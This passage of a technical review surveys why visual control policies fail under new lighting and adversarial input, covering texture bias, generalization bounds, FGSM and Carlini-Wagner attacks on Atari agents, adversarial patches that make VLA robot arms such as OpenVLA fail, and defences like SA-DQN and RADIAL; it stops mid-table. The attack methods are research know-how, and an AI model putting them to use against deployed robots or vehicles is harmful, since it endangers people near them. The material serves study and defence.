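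*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the tests by de Haan and colleagues as simplified because the nuisance factor was added by hand, but treats copying the previous action as a widespread problem for policies that see past observations. A bigger objection to applying this result to lighting is that the cue stops working because the policy's actions differ from the expert's, not because the lighting has changed. A reinforcement learner would also tend to avoid this problem, because it controls the game during training and gets little reward for repeating its previous action.

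*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes causally confused agents as having low error on recorded data but performing poorly once they are in control. Likewise, validating a policy on held-out demonstrations from the same room, under the same lamp, can't reveal that the policy depends on the lamp.

### Texture, shape and the easier cue

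The best-known evidence that networks rely on some cues more than others comes from image classification. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly classify such pictures by shape, but a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photographs, gave the cat picture a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant.

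Texture is plausibly easier for a network to learn than shape because a small patch of skin is enough to identify the texture, while an outline requires combining distant parts of the image. But if the only evidence that texture is easier is that the network learned it, calling it easier explains little about why the network did so. A proper test would measure how hard each cue is to learn separately, for instance by how fast a network learns it alone.

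Later studies suggest that networks' poor use of overall shape is as much of a problem as their bias toward texture. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* concluded that networks register short pieces of edge but not how the pieces fit together. In September 2026, Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* reported on a much larger comparison published in the journal *iScience*. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their team tested people and more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some images were black silhouettes, some showed only a texture such as fur, and some were filled with many small copies of objects, which kept the details but destroyed the outline. No network matched the human pattern across all the conditions, and every network did worse than people on the silhouettes.

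A poor score on silhouettes doesn't prove that a network ignores shape in ordinary photographs, since silhouettes are unlike most of its training images. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports more mixed results for images whose shape and texture conflicted. When only an outer contour showed the shape, the answers of five leading networks matched the shape in 35% of trials, the texture in 27%, and neither in nearly 40%. People scored 87% when asked for the shape and 56% when asked for the texture, but the comparison isn't exact because the networks had no such instruction.

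Researchers disagree about whether networks rely on texture because of their architecture or their training images. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks are fundamentally biased towards texture and that more data won't fix it. That is hard to reconcile with Geirhos and Michaelis's finding that the same ResNet-50 learned to use shape when trained on a restyled version of ImageNet. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) reports an even stronger shape bias after training on fragmented images. Architecture may matter as well. After AlexNet, an early feed-forward network, failed to integrate small visual details, researchers changed one element of its architecture and one of its training data, according to the Kempner Institute.

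All of this is only indirect evidence about policies. A robot policy built on a pretrained vision network may inherit that network's biases, but a game agent that learns from scratch was never trained on ImageNet. Lighting also differs from texture. Using shape should help when someone repaints the table, but a hard shadow adds an edge that a policy could mistake for part of an object's shape.

### A bound on the visual gap

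Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, ask how large the gap can get. Their policy has an encoder φ, which turns the image into features, followed by a part that turns the features into an action. They assume that:

- the next state changes by at most L_s per unit of change in the current state, and by at most L_a per unit of change in the action;
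- the action changes by at most L_π per unit of change in the features, and the features by at most L_φ per unit of change in the image;
- the reward never exceeds r_max in size and changes by at most L_r per unit of change in the action, with a similar limit for changes in the state;
- the visual shift moves the features of any image by a distance of at most ρ.

For an episode of T + 1 steps and n training episodes, they derive, with probability at least 1 − δ,

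gap ≤ 2R + O(r_max √(log(1/δ)/n)) + D + L_r L_π ρ (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ)

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily the available policies could fit random noise. Together with the next term, it accounts for overfitting to a limited number of episodes. D accounts for changes in the dynamics and starting states, and is zero for a purely visual shift. The last term accounts for the new appearance. Lyu and colleagues conclude that keeping ρ small is the most important way to reduce the gap, and report that experiments with changed colours and backgrounds in DeepMind Control support this.

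The derivation of the last term compares the actions the policy would take with and without the visual shift in the same sequence of states. This is a weakness, because in a real run a different action leads to a different next state. If the reward depends only on the agent's position, then L_r = 0 and the last term is zero, even though an agent that turns the wrong way under a new lamp loses reward.

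The same assumptions allow a repair. If the states may drift apart, the distance between them after t steps is at most

L_a L_π ρ (ν^t − 1)/(ν − 1), where ν = L_s + L_a L_π L_φ

If ν is 0.9, the fraction never exceeds 10. If ν is 1.1, it reaches about 1,160 after 50 steps. The same change in the features may therefore be harmless in a stable task but disastrous in an unstable one. These figures are pessimistic because they are calculated as if every reaction of the policy pushed the states further apart, whereas a good policy often brings them back together.

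The bound doesn't apply to the left-right agent, because its action jumps at its threshold and so no finite L_π exists. A small ρ also doesn't guarantee a good policy, since an encoder that gives every image the same features has ρ = 0.

### How small errors grow

Control also magnifies errors simply by requiring many decisions. If a policy has a 1% chance of a harmful error at each step, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 200 steps is

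1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A new lamp that raises the error rate per step from 0.1% to 1% would cut the share of error-free runs from 82% to 13%. An ordinary image recognition test might barely register that change in the error rate.

The errors are also unlikely to be independent. When an arm knocks a bowl over, it faces a scene that the expert never demonstrated, and its next action is more likely to be wrong. Ross and Bagnell gave the standard bound for this in 2010. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. Over T steps, its expected total cost J satisfies

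J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

One factor of T counts the steps at which the first error could happen. The other covers the worst case, in which the policy incurs the maximum loss at every later step. Doubling the length of the task can therefore quadruple the total loss.

With T = 200 and ε = 0.1%, the bound allows a loss of up to 40 steps. The expected loss is about 19 steps if every error ruins the rest of the episode, and 0.2 steps if the policy always recovers at once. With ε = 1%, the bound is 400 steps, which is useless because a 200-step task can't lose more than 200.

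These numbers show why recovery is so valuable, but we can't use them to predict a given lamp's effect on the policy, because the bound takes ε as given and a new lamp changes ε. A fixed lamp can also cause the same error at the same point in every episode, so the calculation that assumes independent errors may be too high or too low. Reinforcement learners practice recovering during training because they encounter the results of their own mistakes, but they do so only under the training light.

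### Intact knowledge and misaligned features

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, offer a different diagnosis for large pretrained robot policies. They divide a VLA into a visual encoder, which represents where things are, and the remaining layers, which combine this with the instruction and choose actions. In their view, a visual change mostly distorts the encoder's output, while the remaining layers still encode how to do the task.

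The main evidence that the policy already had most of the necessary skill is how small a correction it needed. The correction was a single scale and shift for the visual features of π0.5, about 4,000 numbers in all, learned from one demonstration per task. It raised success under new camera viewpoints from 48.5% to 87.1%, and a change that small is unlikely to have taught the robot to grasp.

A policy can have both problems, so this doesn't refute shortcut learning. The left-right agent depends on the lamp's brightness, and yet rescaling its readings is enough to repair it. No adjustment of visual features could repair an agent like the one that saw only Sonic's scoreboard, because it never learned how to respond to an obstacle. A simple correction that works is therefore good evidence of misalignment, and Li and colleagues probably have the better explanation for π0.5 under new viewpoints.

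It is less certain that the correction would also help with lighting. π0.5 loses almost no performance under the lighting changes in LIBERO-Plus, so a correction has little to restore. Applying one scale and shift to the whole image is also poorly suited to shadows and reflections, as is automatic exposure.

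## Adversarial perturbations of a policy's images

An adversarial perturbation targets one network, unlike a new lamp or filter, and can be too small for a person to see. Researchers first studied such perturbations in image classifiers and began applying the same methods to policies in 2017.

### Small changes that fool image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r to an image x that makes a classifier f give a chosen wrong label l:

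minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls this the first attack on deep image classifiers. The exact problem is hard to solve, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for label l.

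They found such a change for every image they tried, in every network they studied. AlexNet, for example, labelled a series of photographs as ostriches after barely visible changes.

Random noise did far less harm than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of 0.063 reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was 51%.

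The changes also transferred between networks. Changes computed for one digit network caused a 20.3% error rate in a smaller one, while slightly larger random noise caused no errors. In the opposite direction, the error rate was 6.6%. An attacker can therefore sometimes fool a network without access to it, but much less often than with access.

### The fast gradient sign method and the Carlini-Wagner formulation

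An attacker can also fix the size of the change in advance. The perturbation budget ε is usually the most that any one pixel may move, and the attacker looks for the most harmful change within it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, finds an approximate answer in one step:

η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

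J is the loss of a network with parameters θ on an image x whose correct label is y. The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The method brightens or darkens each pixel by ε, whichever raises the loss.

On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, this raised the error rate of a linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits. On a photograph, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the label that the network GoogLeNet gave.

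The Carlini-Wagner formulation, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), returns to the smallest successful change:

minimise D(x, x + δ) subject to C(x + δ) = t, with x + δ a valid image

C is the classifier, t is the target label, and D is a distance. D can be the number of changed pixels, the Euclidean length of the change or the largest change to any pixel. In its best-known version, a penalty replaces the condition on the label:

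minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0, maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x + δ) − Zₜ(x + δ))

Zᵢ is the network's score for label i, and c sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty measures how far the target label's score is below the highest score, and it is zero once the two are equal. From then on, the search only makes the perturbation smaller. The loss that Szegedy and colleagues used keeps decreasing as confidence in the target rises, even after the label has changed.

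FGSM computes one gradient per image, while the Carlini-Wagner search computes many. This difference matters when attacking a policy, because the attacker may need a new perturbation at every step.

### What replaces the label in a policy

A photograph of a cat has a correct label, but nobody has recorded the correct action for each frame of a game. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, therefore used the policy's own preferred action a* as the label, on the assumption that a trained policy usually chooses well. The loss becomes

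J = −log π(a*|o)

and FGSM makes the preferred action less likely.

This doesn't work directly for a deep Q-network (DQN), an Atari agent that always takes the action with the largest Q-value. A tiny change in the image almost never changes which value is largest, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues solved this by turning the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, which gives action a the probability e^Q(o,a) / Σ_b e^Q(o,b). They used these probabilities only to compute the attack, and the agent still took the action with the largest Q-value.

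The Carlini-Wagner formulation needs a similar substitution. The scores Zᵢ become action values or the policy's scores for actions, and the target t becomes an action.

### A linear example with 28,224 inputs

The Atari network takes four frames of 84×84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the gap between the values of its two best actions is a linear function of these numbers:

G(o) = Q(o,a₁) − Q(o,a₂) = b + Σᵢ wᵢoᵢ

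Suppose also that the weights wᵢ have a mean absolute value of 0.001. The attacker lowers the gap by moving each input in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. With ε = 0.005, slightly more than one grey level out of 255, the gap falls by

28,224 × 0.001 × 0.005 = 0.141

If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical change is

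√28,224 × 0.001 × 0.005 = 168 × 0.000005 = 0.00084

which is 168 times smaller. If the weights follow a bell curve, the ratio is about 134.

The attacker needs to move each input by only 0.0035 to close a gap of 0.1. If the signs were random, the attacker would have to move each input by about 0.6, more than half the range from black to white.

Goodfellow and colleagues use this argument to explain why adversarial examples exist. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight m, the worst-case change is εmn, which grows in proportion to n, while the effect of random signs grows only with √n.

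Deep networks aren't linear, though. Many divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from an image to its FGSM version and found that it crossed many of these regions, typically more than a line in a random direction did. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the image. The calculation still shows how a large number of small changes can add up, but can't predict how much a real network's output will change.

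### The first attacks on game-playing agents

Huang and colleagues attacked agents that played the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with the algorithms DQN, TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) and A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best. They averaged the score over ten plays of the game.

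The white-box attacks computed a new perturbation from the target policy's parameters at each step. Perturbations limited to 0.001 per input often cut the score by at least half. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies. DQN policies seemed the most vulnerable, although some combinations of game and algorithm had only one policy good enough to test.

Another attack concentrated the same total change on a few pixels. With ε = 0.001, the total is 0.001 × 28,224 ≈ 28, enough to turn 28 inputs from black to white. This attack was the most damaging. In one Pong example, it drew a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

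For the black-box attacks, Huang and colleagues computed the perturbations from another policy they had trained on the same game. The attacks were weaker when that policy was trained with the same algorithm but different starting weights, and weaker still when it was trained with a different algorithm. In most games, the attacks still lowered the score significantly.

The attacks that changed only a few pixels were the exception, and worked nearly as well across algorithms as with full access. One plausible reason is that a false ball misleads any policy that follows the ball, whereas the effect of a faint pattern over the whole image depends more on one network's weights.

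### Random noise, timing and reuse

*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared FGSM with random noise on an A3C agent that played Pong. Noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.02 had little effect, while noise between 0 and 0.05 severely hurt the agent's performance. FGSM succeeded at a budget of 0.001. The comparison slightly favours the noise, because its positive mean also brightens the image.

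They then tested how often the attacker needs to act. Altering only every tenth frame did little harm, but computing a perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the next nine worked as well as computing a new one for every frame.

Kos and Song also made their attack more effective by timing it with the value function, which estimates the return an agent can expect from its current state. They altered frames only when this estimate was high, which in Pong means the agent is close to scoring. This attack altered about 120 frames per game and was much more effective than altering every tenth frame, or about 125 per game. The experiment covered only one game and one algorithm, but it shows that the number of altered frames is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

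*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin et al., 2017) similarly reports that attacking DQN and A3C agents at only 25% of the steps significantly reduced their rewards in five Atari games. The survey *Security Matters* (2018) explains that the attacker picks the steps where the decision is critical.

Their other attack lured the agent into a state the attacker had chosen. It predicted future frames, planned a series of actions leading to that state, and altered each frame so that the agent would take the next action in the plan. In three of the five games, this succeeded more than 70% of the time within 40 steps.

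Attackers can reuse a perturbation well beyond the next nine frames. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) found that the perturbation directions that Atari policies are most sensitive to are correlated across states and even across games. Korkmaz takes this as a sign that policies learn the same fragile features in different training environments. But the policies also process images in much the same way, so part of the similarity may come from the networks' design.

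### Changing an action and causing harm

Making an agent change its action isn't the same as making it do badly. If the Q-values in the linear example are accurate, the gap G is exactly the return that the agent loses by taking the second-best action once and then playing normally. An attack that closes gaps of up to 0.141 therefore costs at most 0.141 each time. If it acts at every step and γ = 0.99, the total loss can reach

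0.141 / (1 − 0.99) = 14.1

The actions that are easiest to change are the ones that matter least, and the damage comes mostly from changing them repeatedly. But a network's Q-values are only estimates, so the gap between two actions' values can also be small where the wrong choice would lose a lot of reward.

Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which changing every action protects the agent. In a small grid world, one end state gives a reward of +1 and another −1. The agent must turn right at the same junction to reach either. An attack that always pushes the agent away from its preferred action discourages that turn, which makes the agent less likely to reach either end state, including the one that gives −1.

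One attack first trains a deceptive policy to minimize return, then perturbs the images so that the victim imitates that policy. In several Atari games, this brought the victim's score nearly to its minimum. A policy's score under plain FGSM can therefore be much higher than its score under the worst perturbation of the same size.

If h(s) is the altered observation in state s, the agent behaves as if its policy were

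π_h(a|s) = π(a|h(s))

This is the induced state policy from the first section, with the attacker in the role of the renderer.

### The objection that nobody has this kind of access

In these early attacks, the attacker must read each observation, compute a gradient and change the pixel values before they reach the network. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that an attacker usually can't modify another agent's observations directly. For example, a pedestrian can change what a car's camera records but can't add noise to arbitrary pixels.

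Two details of the Atari attacks strengthen the objection. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level, so storing the altered input as an 8-bit image would erase the change. The attacker would have to alter the input after that point, inside the agent's software. Each frame also appears in four consecutive stacks. An attacker who could alter only the newest frame would control 7,056 inputs at each step instead of 28,224, and in the linear example could move the gap by only 0.035.

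Someone with that much access could also do simpler and worse things, such as freezing the picture, so they are unlikely to use an invisible attack that changes with every frame. Other attacks need much less access.

### An opponent that wins by lying down

Gleave and colleagues let the attacker control only an opponent in the same game. The players were simulated robots that observed each other's joint positions instead of images. In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it.

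The researchers trained a new blocker against a fixed runner by reinforcement learning, without access to the runner's parameters. The new blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

To find out why the new blocker won, the researchers hid its position from the runner. The runner then won 99% of its games against the new blocker but did worse against the normal one, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. So the new blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by getting in its way.

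Unfamiliarity alone didn't make the positions effective, since blockers that moved at random or didn't move at all won less than 1% of the time. But the attack didn't beat every victim. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the trained opponents did worse than normal ones against two of the three victims.

This threat differs from altered pixels. Every observation was accurate and came from a real state of the game, so there was no visual shift. Both attacks involve searching for inputs that a fixed policy handles badly.

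### Patches in a robot's view

An attacker who can't alter the pixel stream can still put something in front of the camera. An adversarial patch is a printed or digitally inserted picture that covers a small part of the view. The budget limits the patch's area but not the pixel values inside it. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a search for one universal patch that works throughout an episode. The search randomly varies the patch's position, skew and rotation.

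Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, computed adversarial patches against OpenVLA, which divides each dimension of movement into 256 steps. The ordinary attack on classifiers suits it poorly, because changing an output to the neighbouring step hardly changes the arm's movement. They therefore searched for patches that push the movement as far as possible from the correct one, and placed them where they wouldn't cover the robot or the objects.

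Two later attacks need less information. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) computes a fixed patch from only the first frames of an episode, though it still uses information from inside the model. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to produce natural-looking patches. Its black-box version needs only the actions the policy returns for each test image.

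The table shows how often OpenVLA failed with different patches, averaged over four LIBERO task suites.

| Patch | Information used | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.5% |
| Random noise | None | 28.3% |
| Natural-looking picture, not optimised | None | 39.5% |
| Wang and colleagues (2024), strongest patch | Full access to a related model | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues (2026), first 30 frames | Partial access | 81.0% |
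| Han and colleagues | Actions only | 86.0% |

The patches differ in design and placement, so the table doesn't fairly compare the attacks. It does show why a control is important, since a harmless picture alone raised the failure rate by 16 points. Similarly, plain panels near the workspace caused many of the failures in the mirror tests. These papers also count every failed task as a successful attack, including tasks the robot would have failed anyway.

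The attacks work on real robots too. In 2024, Taowen Wang and colleagues reported a success rate of just over 43% for their attack in 100 trials on a real arm. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same arm fails with no patch or with a harmless one. In 2026, Xiaofei Wang and colleagues placed an 18-centimetre printed patch in the workspace, facing the camera. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition.

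These drops are far too large to be chance. But the second experiment also had no harmless printed patch for comparison, so part of the drop may come from adding any bright new object to the scene. Han and colleagues tested a printed patch on a real arm that was putting bread into a basket. The arm froze when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it and froze again when they put it back. The patch clearly caused the freezing, although they give no success rate for the real arm.

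### Damage that outlasts the patch

Removing an adversarial patch doesn't return the arm to where it would have been without the patch. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured how often a robot can still finish its task after the patch is removed. They tested OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Long, a suite of longer tasks. Leaving the patch in both camera images throughout lowered the success rate from 91% to 9%, while a random patch lowered it to 80%.

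They then removed the patch two seconds after it began to affect the robot's actions. The same policy continued from that point with the same number of steps left. It finished the task in 36.2% of the episodes, compared with 95.7% after a random patch.

Wu and colleagues tested whether any equally large errors in the robot's actions would have left it in equally bad positions. They gave the robot a clean view and added random errors to its actions, matching the size of those the patch had caused. The robot finished 89.9% of the time, or 87.0% when the errors also kept pointing in the same direction for the whole episode.

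So neither the size of the errors nor their persistence explains the damage. An optimised patch probably causes errors that are harmful for the particular task and position, but the experiment doesn't identify the mechanism. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ran out of steps, so some of these robots might have finished with more steps.

The experiment was entirely in simulation, with the patch inserted at a fixed place in the wrist camera's image. A printed patch on a table would move across the image as the wrist moved.

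### Stripes that mislead depth cameras

Some harmful patterns require no knowledge of a network. Sara Rampazzi and colleagues found that stripes and other repeated patterns can make stereo cameras measure distance incorrectly, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle ahead by enough to trigger braking.

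A stereo system finds the same point in the images from two cameras and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance Z is

Z = fB/d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. Suppose f is 1,000 pixels and B is 10 centimetres. A shift of 10 pixels then means that the object is 10 metres away. If the object has identical stripes 5 pixels apart, the system may match a stripe with its neighbour and measure a shift of 15 or 5 pixels instead. The object would then seem to be 6.7 or 20 metres away.

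This weakness lies in matching the two images, and the researchers found it in both traditional algorithms and AI models. A striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker. The tests concerned depth estimates, however, so they don't show how a policy that maps pixels directly to actions would respond to stripes.

### How much access an attacker really needs

White-box access can be realistic because many robot policies are public. Anyone can download OpenVLA's parameters and use them to compute a patch. Taowen Wang and colleagues computed some of their patches on the general OpenVLA model and tested them on versions fine-tuned on LIBERO. The strongest patch still caused every task to fail. Keeping a robot's final policy secret may therefore offer little protection if the model it came from is public.

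Patches transfer less reliably to a different kind of model. Han and colleagues tested the universal patch method from *When Robots Obey the Patch* on π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs its actions in a different form. The model failed 26.0% of the time with the patch, compared with 20.8% with a harmless picture. This is a single comparison, in a paper that presents a competing method.

Han and colleagues' black-box patch made π0-FAST fail every time. Computing such a patch took 100 rounds of 2,048 queries, or about 205,000 in total. An attacker with a copy of the robot's software could feasibly run that many, but it would be much harder for someone who can only watch the robot work.

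The objection about access therefore holds for invisible changes to every frame, but not for visible patches when the attacker has the model, a closely related one or unlimited queries. It also matters less when researchers use an attack to measure a policy's sensitivity, since they have full access to the policies they test.

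## Adversarial training and certified robustness for policies

Adversarial training is meant to keep a policy's actions the same when an attacker alters its images. Certification proves that certain alterations can't change an action, or can't lower the return below some level. Both require an exact description of what the attacker may do.

### The state-adversarial decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models attacks on an agent's observations as a state-adversarial decision process. When the true state is s, an adversary ν shows the agent ν(s) instead. The agent then takes action a with probability π(a|ν(s)), but the reward and the next state still depend on s. The adversary must choose ν(s) from a set B(s), which in the Atari experiments contains every image whose pixels each differ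 from those of the true image by at most ε.

Other work on robust reinforcement learning perturbs the dynamics instead. The agent sees the true state, but the transition probabilities are the worst ones for it within some set. This is a good model of a robot carrying a heavier load than in training, but the state-adversarial process is a better model of faulty sensing. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the car and the wall behave as expected, but the car hits the wall because it planned its route from a slightly wrong GPS reading.

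The theory assumes that the adversary follows an unchanging rule based only on the current state. This excludes an attacker who has a fixed budget for a whole episode and must remember how much is left.

### Why there may be no best policy

An ordinary decision process with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is best in every state, and that policy can be deterministic. Zhang and colleagues prove that neither property is guaranteed when there is an adversary.

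Their counterexample has three states in a circle. The agent can stay or move to the next state. Moving earns 1 in state 1, and staying earns 1 in states 2 and 3. With γ = 0.99, earning 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 100. The adversary may show the agent any of the three states.

| Policy | Return from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
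| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without an adversary, the first policy would earn 100 from every state. The adversary reduces this to zero by showing the agent state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in any other state. The coin-tossing policy is unaffected because its actions don't depend on its observations.

A policy that is best from every state would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, as always staying does, and also earn something from state 1. To earn reward from state 1, it must sometimes move when it sees that state. But then the adversary can make it lose reward in states 2 and 3 by showing it state 1.

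This is less serious in practice. If we fix the probability of starting in each state and ask only for the highest average return, a small problem like this one has a best policy again. When all starting states are equally likely, always staying averages 66.7 and flipping a coin averages 50, but always staying earns nothing from state 1.

### A bound on the lost performance

Zhang and colleagues also bound how much return the worst adversary can take from a given policy:

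loss ≤ 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · r_max · D

Here r_max is the largest absolute value of the reward. D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities for a true state s and for any element of B(s). This distance is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if no action has positive probability in both cases.

The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of D is 19,802, but the whole return can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.005. A DQN agent chooses actions deterministically, so D is either 0, in which case the bound guarantees no loss, or 1, in which case it is uninformative. The bound is mainly useful as a reason to train with a penalty on changes in the policy's output.

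### From attacked frames to a penalty

The obvious defence is to attack the agent during training. Behzadan and Munir tried this on Atari games, and Zhang and colleagues repeated it with half of the frames under attack. In Pong, the trained agent still scored −21, the lowest possible score, under attack, and its score without an attack fell from 21 to 10.1. One likely reason is that an agent under attack plays badly, so it gathers poor experience.

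Zhang and colleagues' own method for DQN agents, SA-DQN, leaves the game alone and adds a penalty to the loss:

1. The agent plays without any attack and stores the images it sees.
2. For each stored image s, the network computes its preferred action a*.
3. An optimiser searches B(s) for the image ŝ in which some other action does best compared with a*.
4. The training loss increases by a small multiple of max{Q(ŝ,a) − Q(ŝ,a*), −c}, where a is that other action.

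This is a hinge penalty, so it stops falling once a* leads by at least c for every image in B(s).

Nobody can find the exact worst-case image within the perturbation budget for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated small gradient steps within the budget and finds a bad image, but perhaps not the worst one, so it can miss a real weakness. A convex relaxation replaces the network's nonlinear parts with simpler bounds. This gives an upper bound on the true worst case, so it can penalise a weakness that doesn't exist.

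The preferred action a* is also only the action the network currently rates highest, so if it is wrong, the penalty makes the mistake more stable. The training schedule probably reduces this problem, since the penalty is off for the first 1.5 million frames and ε then rises gradually over the next 4 million.

### Interval propagation and RADIAL

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RADIAL, which computes bounds on the value of every action. It uses interval propagation, which passes a lowest and a highest possible value through each layer of the network instead of a single number.

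Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.4, and the budget is ε = 0.1. The first pixel can then be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, and the second from 0.3 to 0.5. The network is

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

Q(left) = 2h₁ + h₂, Q(right) = h₂

| Quantity | Unaltered image | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| h₂ | 1.1 | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 |
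| Q(left) | 1.7 | 2 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.1 | 2 × 0.5 + 1.3 = 2.3 |
| Q(right) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The highest value for right (1.3) is above the lowest value for left (1.1), so the intervals don't rule out a change of action. But no image within the budget causes one, because in any single image left leads by 2h₁, which is at least 0.2. The intervals are too wide because they combine the lowest h₁, which needs a bright x₂, with the lowest h₂, which needs a dark x₂. SA-DQN bounds the lead itself, which in this example correctly rules out a change of action.

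With ε = 0.05, the intervals shrink to 1.4–2.0 for left and 1.0–1.2 for right. They no longer overlap, which proves that no perturbation up to that size can change the action.

RADIAL's penalty for an image is

Σ_y d(y) · max(0, Q_high(y) − Q_low(a) + d(y)/2)

where a is the action the agent took and d(y) is how much worse action y looks in the unaltered image, or zero if it looks better. In the example d(right) is 0.6, so the penalty is 0.6 × (1.3 − 1.1 + 0.3) = 0.30 at the larger budget and 0.6 × (1.2 − 1.4 + 0.3) = 0.06 at the smaller one. The second is above zero because RADIAL demands a margin as well as separate intervals. Multiplying by d(y) makes confusion between two equally good actions almost free.

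Interval propagation takes little compute. Oikarinen and colleagues needed 17 hours for a RADIAL agent, including its ordinary training, and 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware. Zhang and colleagues report about 50 hours for SA-DQN with a convex relaxation and 15 for an ordinary DQN. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) later added a curriculum to RADIAL.

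### Scores on four Atari games

Oikarinen and colleagues attacked every frame with ten steps of PGD. The robust agents had trained with a budget of 1/255, or one grey level. Scores are averages over 20 games.

| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 |
| | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
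| Freeway | DQN | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
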